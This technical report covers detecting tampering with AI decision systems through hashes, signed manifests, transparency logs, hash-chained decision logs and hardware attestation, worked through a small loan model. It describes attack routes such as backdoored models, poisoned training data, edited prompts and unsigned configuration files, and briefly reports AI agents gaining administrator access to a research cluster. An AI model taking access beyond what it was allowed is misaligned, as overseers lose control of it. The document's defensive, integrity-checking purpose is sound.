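# Detecting tampering with AI decision systems: cryptographic checks on the model and formal proofs about its decisions

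## What can be tampered with, and what would show it

An AI decision system uses a trained model to decide questions such as whether to grant a loan, whether to hold back a payment as suspected fraud, or whether a face at a border gate matches the passport. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the system that can alter its decisions. Two kinds of methods help detect it. Cryptographic checks compare the system in use with a record of the version that somebody reviewed and accepted. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with software, that a model's decisions obey a stated rule for every input in a stated set.

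Watching how the system handles ordinary cases is a poor way to detect tampering. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compared a face recognition model called VGG Face with a version that other researchers had retrained to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appeared in the photograph (a backdoor). On the original test photographs, the altered version lost only 2.35% in accuracy on average, which an operator could easily blame on poor photographs. The abstract of an ICMC conference talk, *A Cryptographic Framework for AI Model Trust and Confidentiality* (2026), describes a bank whose fraud model is secretly altered to treat one account leniently. The bank is hypothetical and the speakers were presenting their own framework, but a change affecting a single account would barely move the bank's monthly accuracy figures.

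### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Most of these systems run on neural networks, which are long calculations made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. During training, an automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. A reviewer therefore learns little from reading the weights, since a large model has billions of them and none is labelled.

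Two units are enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender scales each applicant's income x1 and debt x2 to lie between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.4)

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2 − 0.2

The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0, the system's threshold. h1 is income minus half the debt, h2 is the amount of debt above 0.4, and the weight −3 is the penalty for that excess.

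Now a tamperer changes the weight of −3 to −1. In a separate case, a tamperer leaves the weights alone and lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.7. Three applicants fare as follows.

| Income, debt | h1 | h2 | Approved model | Weight −3 changed to −1 | Threshold lowered to −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6, refused | +0.2, approved | −0.6, approved |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.8, approved | +0.8, approved | +0.8, approved |
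| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2, refused | −0.2, refused | −0.2, approved |

The applicant with heavy debt gets the loan under either change. The applicant with modest debt gets exactly the same score whatever the tamperer does, so her score can't be used to detect the tampering.

Every possible applicant can be drawn as a point in a square. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision switches from one outcome to another, which here are the points with a score of exactly 0. For debts up to 0.4, the boundary is the line x1 = 0.1 + 0.5·x2. For larger debts, the penalty applies and the boundary becomes x1 = 2·x2 − 0.5, which reaches the maximum income of 1 at a debt of 0.75. The approved model therefore refuses everyone whose debt exceeds 0.75, whatever their income.

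Changing the weight from −3 to −1 moves the upper part of the boundary to x1 = x2 − 0.1 and leaves the lower part where it was. The wedge between the old line and the new one covers just under 12% of the square. Everyone in the wedge goes from refused to approved, and nobody else's decision changes. For applicants with debts of 0.4 or less, h2 is zero, so changing the weight that multiplies it has no effect. A lender whose test file contained only such applicants could run a million of them without seeing a difference.

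Le Merrer and Trédan make the general point that someone who sees only a model's answers can tell two models apart if and only if the answers differ on at least one input. Finding such an input is hard because nobody can try every input to a realistic model. In a toy example, they shifted the first-layer weights of a small network by 0.1, which moved the decision boundary just far enough for the network to misclassify some of the points near it.

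Lowering the threshold is less subtle. It flips the decision across about 25% of the square and approves a loan for someone with no income, which a clerk might notice. But it leaves every weight unchanged, so comparing the weights with the originals would not reveal it.

### From application to logged outcome

Suppose the heavily indebted applicant from earlier earns 80,000 and owes 40,000. Preprocessing code turns those figures into (0.8, 0.8). The model computes −0.6, the threshold turns that score into a refusal, and the system writes a line to its log. Somebody could interfere in eight places.

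- The training data. Long before she applied, the lender trained the model on past loans. Someone who relabels heavily indebted defaulters as good payers can push the training towards −1 where honest data would have given −3. The lender then reviews the result and approves it in good faith.
- The stored weights. This is the simple case: open the file, change −3 to −1, save.
- The model served. The approved file sits untouched on the disk while the machine loads a different one. Customers who reach a model over the internet, through an interface known as an API, have particular reason to worry about this, since they never see a file. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list what can happen behind such an interface, often without notice: further training, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money), replacement by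 a model that imitates the original, or a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server.
- The memory of the running machine. A program copies the weights from disk into memory when it starts. Overwriting the copy changes the decisions and leaves the file clean, and a restart wipes away the evidence.
- The code. Suppose preprocessing divides incomes by 100,000 and debts by 50,000. Change the second divisor to 100,000 and our applicant reaches the model as (0.8, 0.4). Her score is now +1.0.
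- The prompt. The loan model has none, but a language model usually does. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary prose, that the operator places ahead of every user's message. Editing one takes no technical skill whatever.
- The threshold, along with any other setting that turns a score into an action.
- The logs. A forged entry changes no score. If the payments office pays out according to the log, though, the forgery gets the applicant her money just as surely, and deleting an entry removes the trace of some other change.

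People often use "the model" to mean the weights alone, so a vendor who promises to detect any change to "the model" may mean only changes to the weight file, which is just one of the eight places. To avoid this confusion, this report uses two terms. The model state is everything that determines how the model decides: weights, architecture (which units there are and how they connect), code, numerical format, prompt, thresholds and other settings. The approved model is the exact version, with its settings, that the responsible party reviewed and accepted.

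The usual tool for comparing files is a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from data so that finding different data with the same value is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. A hash of the weight file, computed on the day of approval and stored safely, can later be compared with the hash of the current file. If the two match, the files are the same down to the last bit. If somebody has changed a weight from −3 to −1, the hash will be completely different, but it won't show where the change is or whether it matters.

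A hash alone may not reveal tampering, because whoever can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. Digital signatures address this by using a secret key, held by the signer, and a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the hash and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. The hash therefore ties a record to particular data, and the signature ties the record to whoever holds the key. A signature still passes the check if a thief made it with a stolen key or if the lender signed the wrong file.

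Both tools also require access to the model. Le Merrer and Trédan note that comparing hashes of the weights is the straightforward way to distinguish an altered model from the original, but that it requires direct access to the model. A bank can hash a file on its own disk but not one on a supplier's server. If the supplier reports a hash, the bank has to trust it unless some further check confirms it.

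### Is it the approved model, and does it decide as it should?

We call these the identity question and the behaviour question. They are separate, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

A model can pass an identity check and still fail a check on its behaviour. If someone doctored the training data and the lender approved the resulting model with −1 in it, every hash will match for as long as the system runs, because the model hasn't changed since approval. The applicant who owes too much will still get her loan. The hashes will also match if the approved model is bad but nobody tampered with it.

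A hash can also flag a change that affects no decisions. If someone replaces h1 with ReLU(2·x1 − x2) and reduces its weight in the score from 2 to 1, the two changes cancel, and every applicant gets exactly the same score as before. The file's hash changes and sets off the alarm, but no test or proof about decisions could detect the edit. By the definition above, the edit isn't tampering, because it can't alter a decision, but the lender would still want to know who made it.

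To prove that a model behaves as it should, someone must first spell out what it should do. Consider the rule that taking on more debt never turns a refusal into an approval. The approved loan model obeys it, but so does the tampered one, because it still applies a penalty of −1 to debt. A correct proof of this rule would therefore miss the tampering. The approved model also obeys the rule that nobody with a debt above 0.75 gets a loan, but the tampered model breaks it for the applicant at (0.8, 0.8), so checking this rule would reveal the tampering. A proof about behaviour protects only against changes that violate the chosen rule. A cryptographic comparison can detect changes without such a rule, but it can't show whether the original model was any good.

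### Detecting a change, preventing it, and guessing at motives

These checks can reveal tampering only after it has happened. Passwords, file permissions and review by a second employee are meant to prevent it. Detection works only if someone checks the current version against a reference copy or hash that the tamperer could not reach.

An incident with Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, shows why it is risky to rely on prevention alone. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody edited Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced. The editor got round xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due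 to an 'unauthorized modification'*, which adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. By xAI's account the edit was to the prompt, so a hash of Grok's weights would have matched throughout.

xAI promised tighter review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Publication is a real step towards detection, since outsiders can now object to a change they dislike. It has a gap, however. A prompt on GitHub is the prompt that xAI has chosen to post, and readers have no way of confirming from the posted text that the running bot uses the same one.

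Tampering could now come from AI agents as well as human insiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's own AI agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is enough to change the software and settings there.

Security specialists put much of their hope in prevention. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank areas of work by importance. Running AI components inside protected hardware came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The ranking is evidence of demand for these tools but gives little indication of whether they are ready. Its aims also differ somewhat from the lender's. The weight module is meant to guard against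 theft or misuse, and the verification item concerns dangerous actions such as an AI system smuggling data out, with no mention of rules about who gets a loan.

Many changes are accidents. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached Grok users, and attribute them to "rogue employees or bad updates". They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that degraded answers to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Those bugs went unnoticed for weeks even though nobody was trying to hide them, so a deliberately hidden change could presumably go undetected for longer.

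For whoever designs the checks, the main difference between accident and intent is that a tamperer can study the test cases first and choose a change that avoids them all, as with the lender whose test file held no large debts. A decent sample of test cases has some chance of catching an accidental change, because nobody chose it to avoid them. Tools for comparing files differ in the same way. Disks and networks use short check values called CRCs, which work well for catching accidentally garbled data, but anyone who understands the formula can adjust a doctored file until its CRC matches the original's, which is infeasible with a modern cryptographic hash.

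The checks usually cannot show whether a change was malicious. A mismatched hash looks the same whether a thief, a careless engineer, a failing disk or an authorised but unrecorded update caused it. Establishing motive takes other evidence, such as who logged in and when.

### The order of the checks

To detect changes to an approved model, the lender needs a record to compare later versions with. The lender creates it by hashing and signing the model's whole state and storing the result where nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. The lender must then compare this record with what is on the machine that runs the model, mainly through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software and data the machine started with. Because a machine that started correctly can still go wrong afterwards, the lender also needs to check individual outputs, either by repeating the computation elsewhere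 or by requiring a cryptographic proof that the approved model produced the answer.

Suppliers often don't offer such cooperation. Customers can still send the model test inputs close to its decision boundary, where even a small change to the model is likely to flip the answer.

All of these address the identity question. Formal verification addresses behaviour by proving that rules such as the debt limit of 0.75 hold for every applicant. Legitimate updates complicate both, since each update invalidates the old hash and possibly the old proofs, and somebody has to establish what still applies. Tampering before approval comes last because it is the hardest to deal with. In that case the damaged model matches the lender's own record, so investigators have to examine the training data and any records kept of the training.

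## Recording the approved model: hashes, signatures and public logs

To record the approved model, the lender lists every file and setting that affects decisions, hashes each one, collects the hashes in a list called a manifest, signs the manifest, and enters the signature in a public log. Each time it loads the model, it first verifies the files against the signed manifest.

### What goes into the manifest

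A hash can reveal changes only to the items it covers, so the list of what to include needs the most care. For the loan model, the list might look like this.

| Entry in the manifest | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Weight file | The multipliers and constants, including the −3 |
| Architecture file | Two ReLU units feeding one score |
| Preprocessing code | Division of income by 100,000 and debt by 50,000 |
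| Settings file | The threshold of 0 and the numerical format |
| Software image | Versions of the operating system and libraries |

The record for a language model must also include the system prompt, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads), the chat template (which arranges a conversation into one text) and the settings that control how random the answers are.

Some settings, such as a threshold, may be stored in a database or in the command that starts the program instead of in a file. The lender should move the threshold into a file and make the program read it from there. Otherwise, the hash covers one copy of the threshold while the program uses another. Text files also need a fixed format, because writing 0 as 0.0 changes the hash without changing any decision.

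If the lender signs only the weight file, the signature still passes after a tamperer lowers the threshold to −0.7, because the threshold is stored in the settings file. Including the settings file in the signed manifest makes verification fail after that edit.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports the same weakness in practice. The attack it describes works when publishers sign only some of the files, such as the weights, so that someone can still edit the templates and configuration. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs blocks the attack completely, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

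### One hash for 140 GB

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. If the whole file has a single hash, checking any part requires reading all of it. A Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes, avoids this.

To build a Merkle tree, software cuts the file into about 34 million blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and hashes each block with SHA-256 to get 32 bytes. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves about 17 million, and repeats this until one hash remains. This 32-byte hash, called the root, covers every block, because changing any block changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

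With only four blocks, A, B, C and D, and H standing for the hash function, the tree is

left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(left, right)

To check block C, a verifier who trusts the root needs only C, H(D) and *left*. She hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get *right*, combines that with *left*, and compares the outcome with the root. Someone who altered C could not feasibly find values for H(D) and *left* that still led to the same root.

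The full-size tree works the same way. Each level doubles the number of blocks a tree can hold, so 34 million blocks need 26 levels. Checking one block therefore takes about 26 neighbouring hashes, or 832 bytes, instead of the full 140 GB. The tree's hashes take up about 2.2 GB in total and can sit on a disk the lender doesn't trust, since only the root needs protection. A machine can check each block whenever it reads one from disk, as the next section describes.

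*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests a single hash for small models, one hash per file for larger ones, and hashes of portions of files for the largest. Separate hashes let several processors share the work, and they let a user who needs only some of the files check just those. CoSAI also suggests computing one root hash over the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to the exact model by a single value. This value, the model root, is also a commitment, because publishing it binds the lender to one model without revealing the model.

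### Signing the manifest

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. An OMS signature is a separate file that accompanies the model, so nobody has to alter the model's own file format to add it. The signature file contains the manifest, with a hash for every file, and one signature over the entire manifest, so a verifier checks weights, configuration and tokenizer as a unit.

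The format lets the signer choose the key. The simplest option is a long-lived key pair, where the signer keeps the secret key safe for years and gives the public key to everyone who needs to verify the signature.

Another option is a certificate, in which a certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. Verifiers then only have to trust the authority, instead of collecting a key from every signer.

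With identity-based signing, nobody has to keep a signing key. Google, which helped develop the model-signing software, argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. It recommends a free public service called Sigstore as the default. When an engineer at the lender signs a model with Sigstore, the following happens.

1. She logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a digital token confirming who she is. An automated training job can log in under an identity of its own.
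2. Her computer generates a new key pair and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to her identity for about ten minutes, and publishes the certificate in a log.
4. Her computer signs the manifest and throws the secret key away.
5. The computer sends the signature, the certificate and the hash of what she signed to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which records the time.

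The recorded time lets somebody verify the signature years later, by confirming that she made it while the certificate was valid.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public append-only record in which outsiders can detect whether an entry was later deleted or altered. It stores entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that independent monitors check that all the old entries are still there and compare roots with one another, so that the operator can't show different versions of the log to different people.

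The identity provider vouches for the signer, so if a thief takes over the engineer's Google account, Fulcio will issue him a certificate in her name and his signature will pass. The certificate will also appear in the public log, but she or her employer can spot it only if one of them is looking. Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for users, and Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. A lender that relies on Sigstore should therefore run a monitor that checks the log for the lender's own identities.

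| Method | What the signer must protect | What the verifier needs beforehand | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The secret key, for years | The signer's public key | Sign until verifiers learn of the theft |
| Certificate | The secret key, until the certificate expires | The authority's root certificate and the signer's expected name | Sign until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
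| Identity-based | A login account | The signer's identity and identity provider | Sign while he controls the account, leaving public entries |

Identity-based signing looks best for most organisations, mainly because signing with a stolen identity leaves a public record. But it needs a connection to Sigstore's services or a private copy of them, so a bank that keeps its servers off the internet may prefer certificates.

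### When the keys or the signing service fail

All three methods depend on somebody generating and guarding keys properly, and two incidents in late 2026 show how badly this can go.

In October 2026 a researcher showed that he had the secret keys behind eight intermediate certificates of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Authorities use intermediate certificates to issue certificates to everyone else, and two of the eight were for signing software. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), one secret key was the number 4, and the other seven were nearly as small. Anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since April 2025. Browser makers blocked the certificates within hours, but other software takes much longer to do so.

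Sigstore itself had a serious flaw. *No, not RSA-2048* (2026), from the software security company Chainguard, describes how Sigstore accepted a malformed public key under which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen login token could obtain a ten-minute certificate for this key and a trusted timestamp for the signature. Because the signature is the same for every file, the timestamp would also work for new files, so the attacker could sign as the victim forever. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone verifying models with an older version should update it.

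### What the verifier must decide in advance

A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the model, so the verifier also has to know who should have signed it. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the Sigstore command for verifying a model takes the signer's expected identity and identity provider as inputs. A verifier who accepted any valid Sigstore signature would accept a model signed by anyone with a Google account.

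The identity must also be one that nobody else can acquire. npm, a large public library of JavaScript software, let authors name the GitHub repository (an online project folder) that could publish their packages. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm checked the repository's name but not its permanent ID number. If the author renamed the repository, anyone could register the old name and publish in the author's place. The resulting package carried a valid signed build record that named the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the old name, a verifier who knew only the name would have found nothing wrong.

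A signature from the right person doesn't show that a model is the currently approved version. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model that the right person once signed. If the lender signed a version last year with a penalty of −1 and then replaced it because it approved too many bad loans, the old version's signature is still valid. CoSAI overstates the protection when it writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, since a distributor who can't forge a new version may still hand out an old one. The verifier should therefore specify the model's name and version, or the exact model root.

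The system must also not start if the check can't be completed. An attacker who can replace a model can usually delete the signature next to it, so only warning about a missing signature gives no protection. Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers, blocks the model whenever the signature is missing, the verifier crashes or the source of trusted keys can't be reached. This lets an attacker stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as less harmful than running an unverified model.

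CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the model just before loading it from disk into memory. Checking during the download is faster but misses any later change to the file. In Kliukovkin's test on a cloud server, hashing 140 GB during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards raised the total from 37 minutes to 57. For a model that decides loans, an extra twenty minutes at start-up seems reasonable, unless the lender starts new copies many times a day.

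CoSAI says that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness, although a signer can attach test results to the signature. The signature then proves who reported the results, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe them.

### Quantised and converted copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which someone else made and uploaded, instead of the file the developer signed. Quantising stores the weights in fewer digits and may change every byte of them, so users can't check the copy against the developer's signature.

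The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person can also sign a copy with a backdoor. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get an identical file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders could do this for the most downloaded models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. None of the 198 repositories recorded everything Liu and Tsai's procedure required. The missing information in every case was the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for rounding numbers.

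These details matter because a processor may calculate a·b + c in one step or two, and the two methods round slightly differently. During quantisation, that tiny difference can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights. Using only the published information, Liu and Tsai could reproduce just one of eight files from four repositories. When they added the exact precision used for each part of the model and the right rounding setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a common type of processor.

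Liu and Tsai recommend accepting a copy only if it matches the approved model exactly. They tried statistical tests for telling harmless rounding differences from tampering, but a small targeted edit passed the tests. Exact matching is practical for recent versions of the software. On the machines they tested, one compiler setting removed the rounding differences with no measurable loss of quality.

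A lender that quantises its own model should test and approve the result as a new model and give it its own manifest. CoSAI likewise calls for a new signature after quantisation or further training. The lender should also record the software version, the build settings and the hash of any calibration file (statistics from sample text that guide the rounding), and keep the file itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, the new file differed slightly and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers.

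### Who signs, and who checks

Several large vendors now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announces that Cohere signs all its Command models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. IBM signs its Granite language models. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, versions up to 4.2 use a Sigstore identity and versions from 5.0 use an ordinary certificate, and IBM still calls the feature experimental.

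Model-sharing sites could also sign models on their users' behalf. In an experiment, Google's data science site Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and recorded every signing in Sigstore's log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as a blueprint for other sites. Automatic signing requires no effort from uploaders, which probably matters most for adoption, but it can't reveal tampering before the upload.

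Outside these companies, signing seems to be rare. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. The last overall count, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. That study predates OMS and counted signatures on individual changes, so the share today could be quite different. Even those signatures were hard to check independently. Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys, so *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the site's own "verified" labels.

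Checking model signatures lags behind signing models. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual job, and that his proposal to automate it in KServe was under review. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that awkward tools can also lead people to set up verification wrongly or skip it.

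CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, an organisation signs its models. At the next, it links signatures so that a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to the original. At the highest, it adds signed claims about training data and tests, and software rejects any model that breaks the organisation's rules. The vendors' announcements mostly describe the lowest level. The lowest level is enough for a lender protecting a model on its own machines, provided the manifest is complete and software blocks any model that fails the signature check.

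### Logging the decisions

The same tools can protect the record of what the model decided. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. For a loan decision, the lender computes

entry hash = H(number, time, model root, input hash, output, previous entry hash)

Suppose the log records the decisions on the three applicants from earlier: number 1 refused, number 2 approved, number 3 refused. If somebody changes the first decision to "approved", the hash of entry 1 will no longer match the copy stored in entry 2, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. They would also notice if entry 2 were deleted, because entry 3 contains its hash.

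But the formula uses no secret, so a tamperer who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 1 and recompute everything after it. To stop this, the lender must regularly put the latest hash where its own staff can't change it, such as with an auditor or in a public transparency log. Sigstore's log holds signatures, so the lender could sign a small file containing the day's last hash and log that signature. Anyone who later rewrites the day's entries will get a different last hash. Until the lender sends out the hash, a tamperer can alter the day's entries or cut off the most recent ones without leaving a trace.

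A decision that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, so finding it requires a second record, such as the list of payments. If the payments office is required to pay only loans with a logged approval, and someone regularly compares the two lists, an unlogged loan will show up as a payment with no matching log entry. The lender can also give every applicant a receipt with the number and hash of her entry, which she can later use to show that the entry existed.

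A chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was written. A tampered system could run the model with −1 in it and record the approved model root next to every decision. To rule that out, the lender needs evidence from the hardware or from the computation itself.

Anyone holding the log could work out an applicant's finances from the input hash by hashing every possible combination of income and debt. Incomes up to 100,000 and debts up to 50,000, in whole numbers, give about 5 billion combinations, which a modern graphics card can hash within minutes. Adding a long random number to each input before hashing prevents this. The lender stores the random number with the application, and if it later deletes both, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the applicant.

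Checking an entry in a chain means recomputing every entry between it and the last published hash. A busy lender can instead put each day's entries in a Merkle tree and publish the root. Proving that one decision is in a tree of a million then takes 20 hashes.

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires event logs, but it doesn't require hashes, signatures or public logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the system worked and identify risks and substantial modifications. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, so the loan model would fall under the rule and the bank's fraud model probably would not. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six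 months. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a lender should check the current date.

None of these articles mentions hashes, signatures or any other way of making changes to a log visible. An ordinary database that an administrator can edit seems to satisfy the wording of Article 12. However, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a regulator might read that as a reason to protect the logs. A lender that keeps a hash chain and deletes old entries once the retention period ends should save the hash of the last entry it deletes, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked.

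## Checking which model a machine is running: hardware attestation

A signed manifest shows which model the lender approved, but not which model a server has loaded. A tampered server can report the approved hash while running something else. Hardware attestation therefore has the processor sign a statement about the software it started with, using a key that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract.

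Suppose the lender rents a server from a cloud company. The company's staff control the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and can normally read or change anything in the lender's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, then called a confidential virtual machine, by encrypting its memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives.

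### One attestation, step by step

The measuring begins when the virtual machine starts. The hardware hashes the first piece of firmware, the firmware hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system) before starting it, and each later stage does the same for the next. This procedure, measured boot, stores its results in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Adding an entry works much like adding one to a hash-chained log:

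new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. A doctored kernel can't be hidden, because that would require finding an input that returns the register to the approved value.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how a customer checks these registers in Model Vault Encrypted, the company's service for running language models inside TEEs. For AMD processors, a program on the customer's own computer checks the registers.

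1. The program sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server returns a report containing the nonce, the measurements and a public encryption key. The matching secret key never leaves the confidential virtual machine.
3. The program checks that the signatures on the report trace back to AMD, whose certificates vouch for keys built into its chips. It also checks the nonce, since a recording of an earlier report would contain the wrong one.
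4. It confirms that debugging is off, because a debugger would let the operator look inside the virtual machine.
5. It compares the measurements with a list of expected values.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's request with the public key from the report. If anything fails, it refuses to connect.

On Intel processors, a service called Intel Trust Authority does most of this checking and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's program then checks the token. This is simpler for the customer, but it means relying on Intel for the check as well as the chip.

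The fifth step is reliable only if the list of expected values is correct. If the software is open source and always builds to the same bits, the customer can build it and calculate the expected measurements herself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists a free tool for this. A customer who instead takes the list from the supplier learns only that the server matches what the supplier published, which would reveal tampering by the cloud company but not by the supplier.

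### Why the processor and the GPU both need checking

The two-unit loan model could run entirely on an ordinary processor, but large models need GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that these models' weights pass through the GPU's own memory. If the TEE covered only the processor, the operator could change −3 to −1 in that memory without touching the virtual machine.

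NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU derives an attestation key each time it starts and signs the public half with an identity key built into the chip. The verifier traces that identity key to NVIDIA and compares the GPU's firmware and driver with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how systems with several Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between them.

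Checking the GPU alone isn't enough either. In *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority*, Intel (2026) explains that the confidential virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and controls what goes into it. Intel's sample report for two Blackwell GPUs covers the chip type, whether debugging is off, and whether the firmware and driver match NVIDIA's values. The report has no field for the model's weights, so a genuine GPU running the model with −1 in it would pass every check.

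Intel recommends attesting both chips together, and each request can include up to eight GPUs. Inference (running a trained model) is only slightly slower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link slows a language model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

### The weights arrive after the measurement

Measured boot covers what the machine loads while it starts. The program that runs the model reads the weights from disk afterwards, so a basic attestation looks the same whether the disk holds −3 or −1. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes this gap and Modelwrap, the company's open-source tool for closing it. Tinfoil runs models in TEEs for its customers, and the description and measurements that follow are its own.

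1. Modelwrap downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with the site's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over the image, which reduces the whole image to one root hash.
3. Tinfoil puts the root in the kernel command line, a list of settings that the kernel receives at start-up. Measured boot includes this list, so the attestation covers the root before the machine has read a single weight.
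4. Each time the program reads a block of the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result is wrong, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

Someone who changes −3 to −1 on the disk will cause a read error, and the model won't load. If he also replaces the root hash in the command line with one that matches the altered disk, the model will load normally, but the measurements will no longer match the customer's expected values. The measurements also cover the kernel, so he can't switch off dm-verity without changing them.

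Tinfoil considered checking a signature on the model files before loading them, as the Sigstore tools do, but decided against it because a malicious host could change the disk after the check and before the program reads the weights. dm-verity leaves no such gap because it checks the same data that it passes on.

The hash tree adds 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of model, or about 0.8%. dm-verity groups hashes in sets of 128 instead of pairs, so a 140 GB model needs four levels of hashes rather than 26. Packaging took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB one, and the operator does it once per version. Loading has the largest overhead. Reading a model from a fast disk, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer with the checks on. A newer version of Linux should reduce this slowdown somewhat. dm-verity does no further checks once the weights are in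 GPU memory, so the model runs at full speed.

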